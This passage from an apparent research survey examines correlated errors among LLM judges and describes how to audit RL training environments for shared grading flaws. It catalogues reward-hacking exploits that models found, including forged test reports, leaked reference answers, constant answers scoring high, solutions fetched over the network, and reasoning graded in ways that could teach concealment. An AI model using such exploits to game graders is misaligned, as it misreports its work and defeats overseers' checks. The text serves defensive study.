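The effective number was close to 2 throughout, but the gap to independent voting ranged from 7 to 22 percentage points. The gap was smaller where the judges were more accurate, because there were fewer errors to share. We therefore can't infer from an effective number of 2 how many wrong outputs get through.

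Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some items are difficult for everyone, which could explain part of the correlation. To control for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and estimated each judge's errors separately in each group. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap on the main task with three groups and 13.5% with ten. In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. The mean correlation fell to 0.06, which is roughly what the measured difficulty produces by itself.

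These controls cover only what people find difficult. If a sentence pair is easy for people but confuses every language model, the analysis counts it as a shared weakness of the judges. That seems right for a panel made up only of language models, but it means the remaining correlation need not come from shared training data or any other single source.

Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 effective votes. This probably overstates how independent human judges are, because the calculation drew the labels independently from the pooled answers to each item and so excluded any tendency of particular people to err together.

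The study counted every kind of error, including correct answers that the judges rejected. An exploit depends only on false acceptances, so an equivalent test of graders should use only wrong outputs.

### Model families and shared mistakes

The evidence suggests that choosing models from different companies increases a panel's independence less than developers might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined cases in which two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the *same* wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the rates were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement must come from wrong answers that are especially tempting, which the random baseline doesn't account for.

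Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was also associated with 5.5 points more agreement. Two strong judges from different companies may therefore make few errors but share many of them.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Comparing errors can reveal a likely common origin that a list of grading components would not show.

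When the researchers used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The same can happen in reinforcement learning if a model and its judge start with the same misconception. Training will then reward the model's wrong answers even if the model never tries to cheat.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the links between judges with a model that physicists use for magnets. For a given true label,

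P(votes) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

where the second sum counts each pair of judges once. The vote vⱼ is 1 if judge j answers yes and 0 otherwise, and hⱼ sets that judge's own tendency to answer yes. The coupling Wⱼₖ links two judges. A positive coupling means that both answer yes more often than their separate tendencies would produce.

In one of the paper's examples, there are three judges, and the first and third usually agree. The first votes no and the other two vote yes. Assuming independence gives a 97% probability that yes is correct, but the true probability is 4%. The first and third judges rarely split this way, and this combination of three votes is much less likely when yes is correct than when it isn't.

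A conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues compares the average couplings within and across families.

| Task | Anthropic pairs | Meta pairs | DeepSeek pair | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.296 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.111 |

Couplings are higher within families than between them in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is the DeepSeek pair on summaries, although the poster calls the pattern consistent. On search results, most of the differences are small, and the poster gives no margins of error. The clearest pattern is that judges from different families are also coupled on all three tasks.

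Kohli's results are consistent with this. On average, correlations within a family were only 0.047 higher than those across families, and the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

Researchers agree less on whether better statistics can make up for shared error. With six judges, the Ising model was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on the three tasks. The standard weighting methods that Kohli tested reliably closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, but Kohli did not test an Ising model. The Ising model infers the true labels from the votes, so an error common to all the judges can still lead to a wrong label.

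### Difficulty, wrong gold labels and small samples

Graders that have nothing in common will still make correlated errors if some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose two graders each accept 2% of easy wrong outputs and 18% of hard ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the graders' errors are otherwise independent. Each grader then accepts 10% of wrong outputs overall, both accept the same 1.64%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.07. Comparing only outputs of similar difficulty would remove this correlation.

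Whether to correct the shared error rate for how hard the outputs are to judge depends on the purpose. The uncorrected rate is the right one for predicting how often an exploit will earn reward from both graders, since the reward is the same whatever caused the errors. If the purpose is to decide whether to replace a shared judge or harness, the corrected rate is better, because a new component would not make the outputs any easier to judge.

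A faulty gold check can distort the estimate more than difficulty can. Suppose two graders are each wrong on 2% of answers, their errors are independent, and the gold check is wrong on 5%. In most of the graders' apparent errors, both graders will have been right and the gold check wrong, so the measured correlation will be about 0.69 instead of zero.

Contested labels probably account for some of the shared error in Kohli's study, but they can't explain all of it. Of the 51 sentence pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the items with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the effective number was still only 2.67. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found a correlation of 0.28 between models' answers on curated claims with almost no labeling errors.

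Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that measures one grader's errors against one gold check and the other grader's errors against a second. If the two checks make independent mistakes, those mistakes no longer create a false correlation between the graders' errors. In the example above, the measured correlation would fall from 0.69 to zero.

Two such checks are hard to find outside fields with exact answers. Afrin and Shihab compared scores from two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts.

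The lower the first grader's false-positive rate, the more wrong outputs the estimate needs. Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300 items, but the judges in that study were wrong about a third of the time. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the first grader would pass only about 30 of 300 wrong outputs. If the second grader also passes 18 of those, the conditional error rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same precision would take 3,000 wrong outputs.

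Grading more outputs can't make up for having too few graders. For a single class of exploit, four graders provide only four values for estimating how much graders differ. Under the usual assumption of normality, the 95% interval for the variance between graders runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. With 20 graders, it runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times. Correlation also varies widely between pairs of graders. Kohli's least correlated pair (0.16) would count as 1.7 effective votes and the most correlated pair (0.60) as 1.25, so a study of only two judges could have reached either result.

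### Ordinary outputs and optimized ones

The studies of judge panels and model families all used ordinary answers. Training against a grader changes the mix of outputs, so a correlation measured before training may be a poor predictor of the correlation once training begins.

Suppose 1% of a model's wrong outputs use an exploit that always fools two graders, A and B. Another 1% use an exploit that always fools A but has no special effect on B. Each grader independently accepts 5% of all other wrong outputs. The model then trains against A until one of the exploits makes up 80% of its wrong outputs and the other has disappeared.

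| Wrong outputs tested | Share of those fooling A that also fool B |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19% |
| After the model learns the exploit that fools both | 99% |
| After the model learns the exploit that fools only A | 5% |

The graders are the same in every row, so an audit before training would have found a conditional error rate of 19% and would not have predicted either outcome. Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula could help predict which exploit the model learns first, but only among exploits that researchers already know about.

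Experiments have found evidence of both shared and unshared grader errors. Agreement between Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models fell during training, which suggests that the model was learning to exploit flaws that only some of them had. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, two small judges agreed almost equally well with a reference judge on ordinary answers, but exploits learned from one also fooled the reference, while exploits learned from the other did not.

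Afrin and Shihab calculate how much a simple form of optimization can gain from shared error. A program generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel. If v is the variance of the panel's average error, that score is expected to overstate the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant bias on that prompt. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 lower this limit by 32% compared with one judge, while nine independent judges would lower it by 67%. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never lower it by more than about 37% in total.

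The formula assumes that the judges' errors keep the same distribution while the program searches, which may not hold in reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab also tested real judges on arithmetic problems. Compared with single judges, a panel of five reduced the overstatement by 0.107 on their scale but raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by only 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so there was little room to improve.

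A reliable estimate needs wrong outputs from the untrained model, from a model trained against the first grader and from a model trained against the second. Both graders and the gold check score every output. Testing several checkpoints would show whether the overlap between the graders' errors changes as the model moves from one exploit to another.

For the trained models, the conditional error rate is a better measure than the correlation. A successful exploit may bring the training grader's false-positive rate close to 100%, and at exactly 100% the correlation is undefined because that grader's errors no longer vary. The share of the training grader's false positives that the other grader also passes is still easy to calculate.

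## Auditing a training mix for shared grading components

A developer can estimate how far a grading flaw might spread through a training mix without training another model. To do this, the developer lists the grading components and the environments that depend on each, weights each component by the training episodes it grades, tests every grader for known kinds of exploit, confirms the exploits that appear to work, and groups them by component. Published audits usually skip the grouping by component and report exploits by task or by type of flaw.

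### Listing the components

The inventory has one row for each environment and one column for each of the eight grading components in the crossed design, from the tests to the aggregation rule. Each entry needs an exact version. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments and found that some graded repeat submissions again. They fixed this in the environments' shared software development kit (SDK), and 48 environments switched to the new release. An inventory that listed only the SDK's name would not distinguish environments with the fix from those without it.

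The inventory should also record where the tasks, tests and rubrics came from. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) attacked tasks from five public benchmarks for command-line agents. The benchmarks list 1,968 tasks in total, but only 1,860 are distinct. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 88 also appear in the original Terminal-Bench, so an auditor who treated the two as separate would count many flaws twice.

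Two more columns should describe what each grader receives and what it sends back to the model, because a list of software packages would not show leaked grading information. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 environments revealed reference answers, rubrics or the names of hidden tests, most often through feedback to the agent.

### Weighting by training episodes

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. A component's weight is the share of training episodes in which it helps to set the reward:

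weight of a component = sum of the episode shares of all environments that use it

Counting tasks can give a very different answer from counting environments. In *Avalon-M1*, science and education supplied 85% of the 2.2 million tasks but only 22 of the 147 environments. The training system chose an environment first and then a task within it, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of a grader's influence. It also favored environments where the model's performance was changing fastest, so the sampling weights shifted during training. An audit therefore needs the logged episodes as well as the planned mix.

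A task's share of computing resources can also be a poor guide to its share of training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, trained 27-billion-parameter models on four kinds of agent task. In the second stage, only the office tasks used a language-model judge. They had 5% of the slots for running attempts but supplied 25% of the attempts in each update, because slower environments needed more slots to keep up. An auditor who weighted tasks by slots would underestimate the judge's influence by a factor of five.

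Some episodes affect training more than others. When an algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, it learns nothing from equal rewards. In CodeWorld, the feature-writing environment in *MACO-RL*, the screening model failed all eight attempts on 83% of the tasks. An exploit that works on such tasks can supply much of the reward. In one early run, models recovered existing solutions from the environment in 12.3% of CodeWorld attempts, and these made up 42.8% of rewarded attempts. A second set of weights, based on rewarded episodes, would show this influence.

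### Running the same probes against every grader

The audit then submits the same kinds of faulty output to every grader. Using the same probes throughout makes the results comparable between environments.

| Probe | Expected result from a sound grader |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Full reward |
| Empty or constant answer | Reward close to zero |
| Reference output with deliberate errors | No reward |
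| Worthless answer known to fool other judges | No reward |
| Search for the reference answer from inside the environment | Nothing found |
| Same output with different written reasoning | Same reward, if the reasoning should not count |

Simple probes can expose serious flaws. In one *Avalon-M1* environment, the agent had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. A program that always reported an error scored 75% as high as the best honest program, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

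Deliberately damaged outputs can reveal grader flaws that an attacking model misses. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan created 780 damaged versions of correct outputs for 40 science tasks. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. Rajan's attacker model had not exploited any of those five.

The probe with different reasoning comes from Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which discusses an error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its reward function in about 8% of training episodes. Rewarding the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions, which makes cheating harder to detect. Redwood also suggests reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. At a rate of 8%, the chance that the sample contains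 an affected input is above 99.9% (1 − 0.92^100). For an earlier fault that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the chance would have been below 1%. Reading a few inputs from every environment would help catch faults confined to rarely used ones.

An attacker model can search for flaws that aren't on the list, but the result depends on the attacker. Rajan asked two Claude models to write incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table uses the November 2026 version of the study and gives averages over three runs for Sonnet 5.5.

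| Attacker | Tasks that accepted an exploit | Tasks where the exploit failed on an input described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row. A developer who attacked one environment with Sonnet 4 and another with Sonnet 5.5 could easily mistake the difference between the attackers for a difference between the graders.

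An audit can also use training records. Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for impossible results, failed sessions, signs of leaked answers and large groups of identical scores. They also rebuilt the submissions from each environment's three best sessions. They report that they first found many kinds of fault in these records rather than through code review.

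### Confirming hits by execution

A patch that passes the tests may be correct even if its author was trying to cheat. With Sonnet 4 as the attacker, at least one patch passed the tests on 14 of Rajan's 49 tasks (28.6%). On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it, so the correct exploit rate was 11 of 49 (22.4%).

The problem was worse when the attacker had not seen the reference fix. In that condition, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches matched the fix. Rajan suggests that when the repair is small, the shortest passing patch is often the correct one, though the model may also have memorized some fixes. To separate exploits from correct patches, Rajan compared the changed lines with those in the reference fix, then ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs.

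Running a patch and the reference fix can show that they behave differently, but not that the patch is wrong, because many bugs have several valid fixes. Rajan also checked 873 recorded attempts from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. All of them had passed the tests used to select the training data.

| Finding | Share of the 873 attempts |
|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the reference fix on some input | 60.7% |
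| Behaved differently on an input described in the task | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by a model reviewer | 6.9% |

The last share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two model reviews. No person labeled these cases. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the rate was similar, at 5.4%.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that the task requires the behavior being tested. An agent writes a new test, which counts only if the reference solution passes it, the suspect patch fails it, and a second agent agrees that the task's instructions require the behavior it tests. The method rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing patches across five benchmarks. Each new test can also be reused on other attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, sampling attempts and reusing the tests found 72.4% of the faulty patches at 15.4% of the cost.

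Counts from different audits are hard to compare because they use different rules for confirming a hit. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed 0.9% as wrong. The two audits examined different models and attempts, and Rajan's stricter rule was meant to give a lower bound.

The same difficulty affects *Terminal Wrench*. Bercovich and colleagues ran more than 40,000 attacks, selected 395 tasks for further testing and confirmed that 331 were hackable, which is 17.8% of all 1,860 tasks. They used a language-model judge and manual spot checks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives 323 hackable environments for the same dataset. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also describes 3,632 successful attacks on 1,860 tasks, but counts 409 environments.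 An audit therefore has to apply the same rule to every grader before comparing them.

The audit software can also fail. One of Rajan's scripts skipped any parts of a patch that did not apply and ran the tests anyway. An audit should record "could not run" as a separate result, because counting it as a rejection would make a grader look safer than it is.

Rajan's results, even if well confirmed, are rates per task, so they do not show whether the 11 tasks that Sonnet 4 exploited shared one flaw or had 11 separate ones. Some of the exploits clearly depended on one task's tests, such as a patch that worked only for the file names used there. To measure overlap, an auditor would need to try the same class of exploit on every task and record where it worked.

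### Grouping the hits in a six-environment mix

Suppose an audit of six environments gives these invented results. The last three columns show whether each probe succeeded.

| Environment | Share of episodes | Harness | Judge | Forged test report | Answer left in the environment | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 35% | H1 | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| New features | 25% | H1 | None | Yes | Yes | No |
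| Command-line tasks | 15% | H1 | None | Yes | No | No |
| Office tasks | 10% | H2 | J1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medical questions | 10% | H3 | J1 | No | No | Yes |
| Mathematics | 5% | H3 | None | No | No | No |

Half the environments use harness H1, but it determines the reward in 75% of episodes. Two episodes chosen at random have a 60% chance of using the same harness (0.75² + 0.10² + 0.15²). If errors were perfectly correlated within a harness and independent between harnesses, the effective number of graders would be about 1.7.

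The forged report works in every environment with harness H1 and nowhere else, so H1 is the most likely cause, and repairing it might protect 75% of episodes. The empty answer works in the environments that use judge J1, and affects 20% of episodes. Leftover answers affect 70% of episodes, but neither the harness nor the judge explains where they occur. The auditor would have to check the container images and the tasks' origins, and might have to repair three environments separately.

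With so few environments, a match between a component and a set of hits is weak evidence. If three hits fell on the six environments at random, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of hitting exactly the three that use H1. A better test is to change the component by running the tests for new features in H2 instead of H1. If the forged report then fails, the flaw is probably in H1. If the report still works, the auditor should look at the parts of the environment that didn't change.

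### Shared code, copied conventions and repeated mistakes

The same fault can appear in several environments because they run the same code, because their builders copied the same way of doing things, or because separate teams made the same mistake. *Avalon-M1* shows how hard these causes are to separate afterwards. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories and also changed the SDK, the sandbox platform and the software that ran the agents. They group the faults by mechanism, so the last column below is an inference from their descriptions. The categories overlap.

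| Fault | Environments fixed | Likely location |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, rubrics or hidden test names shown to the agent | 60 | Mostly feedback code in separate environments |
| Sessions ended by crashes or resource limits | 49 | Partly the SDK and sandbox |
| Repeat submissions graded again | 48 | SDK |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 | Separate environments |
| High scores for constant answers | 16 | Separate scoring rules |
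| Work handed to an existing tool | 15 | Separate build checks, with a sandbox problem in at least one case |
| Solutions recoverable from files, history or the network | 14 | Task construction, often in open datasets |
| Failures of language-model graders | 11 | Unclear |

The repeat submissions are the clearest example of shared code. The sandbox problem involved how a grader interacted with a shared platform. The grader was supposed to run submitted programs with restricted access, but the restriction could not start in the sandbox, so the grader silently ran them without it. Any other environment that relied on the same restriction would have had the same problem.

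Most of the faults that rewarded agents for bad work seem to have been in individual environments. But the table can't show what fraction of all faults were shared, because it leaves out fixes to the SDK, the sandbox and the agent software. A single fix to one of these could have protected all 147 environments without adding to any of the counts.

Coding tasks provide good evidence that environments can share a flaw through copied conventions, even without running the same code. Builders often start from a real repository and remove or undo part of it, which can leave traces of the solution. Zarov and colleagues found such traces, in different forms, in four open datasets. In one of them, MiMo's coding environment, about a fifth of the tasks still contained the solution. Zhang and colleagues found leaks through repository history in their own bug-fixing environment and in SWE-bench Verified.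 *MiMo-V2.6* calls leaked solutions a recurring failure in repository repair, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes cleaning histories and removing files to prevent them.

The causes are harder to separate when one environment is adapted from another. Zhang and colleagues built CodeWorld by adapting the process that produced FeatureBench, which they also used for testing. Models found leftover copies of the target code in both. The paper doesn't establish whether the construction process left them there. Either way, a model that learned to look for such copies in CodeWorld could have gained points on FeatureBench without getting better at programming. The researchers removed the leaks they identified.

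The exposure of written reasoning to graders is the best evidence for independent repetition of a mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the same mistake at OpenAI, which is unlikely to have used the same training code as Anthropic. Within Anthropic, the error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and technology environments. Redwood Research speculates that several teams made the mistake separately, but a single bug in shared code would produce the same pattern.

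*Terminal Wrench* may contain more repetition of this kind. Bercovich and colleagues say the exploits were specific to each task rather than to the harness, but 62% of the successful attacks were programs that passed the tests without doing the real work. Separate test writers may have left similar gaps. The pattern could also come from the habits of the attackers, which were only three models instructed to look for ways around the tests.

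An auditor can start with the code. If repairing one package removes the hits everywhere, that package was responsible. If separate files contain similar faulty lines, their edit histories may lead back to a template, and the auditor can then search for other environments built from it. If there is no common package or template, the cause is most likely a repeated mistake, and an automatic check on every new environment would be a better remedy. OpenAI built a detector for exposed reasoning and scanned earlier training runs with it, which works whatever the cause.

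### What an inventory misses

Judges from different companies often share errors, which an inventory doesn't reveal. In *MACO-RL*, the training judge was Qwen3.5-397B, while the two office-task evaluations used Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An inventory would list these as three separate judges. It would also omit a possible link between the training judge and one of the models it graded, Qwen3.5-27B, unless it had a column for the model in training.

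An inventory also goes out of date. After Zarov and colleagues removed solutions from the history of one coding dataset, agents in 24 of 66 sessions obtained the repository or the published fix over the network. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The network route had existed all along, but it mattered much more once the easier one was closed. Probes should therefore run again after each repair, including in environments that the repair did not touch.

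The component weights indicate where an exploit could earn reward, but the crossed design is still needed to measure whether a model tries the exploit and whether that behavior transfers to other environments.

Outsiders can rarely carry out even the first two steps. *Avalon-M1* is unusually open about its faults, but it counts environments by sector and by fault category separately. A reader can't tell whether the 60 environments that revealed answers include most of the 48 with the SDK fault, or how many training episodes either group supplied. Anthropic's figure of 8% gives the share of episodes but not the component responsible. A developer could fill both gaps without revealing tasks by publishing the table with code names for the environments and components, along with episode shares and probe results.
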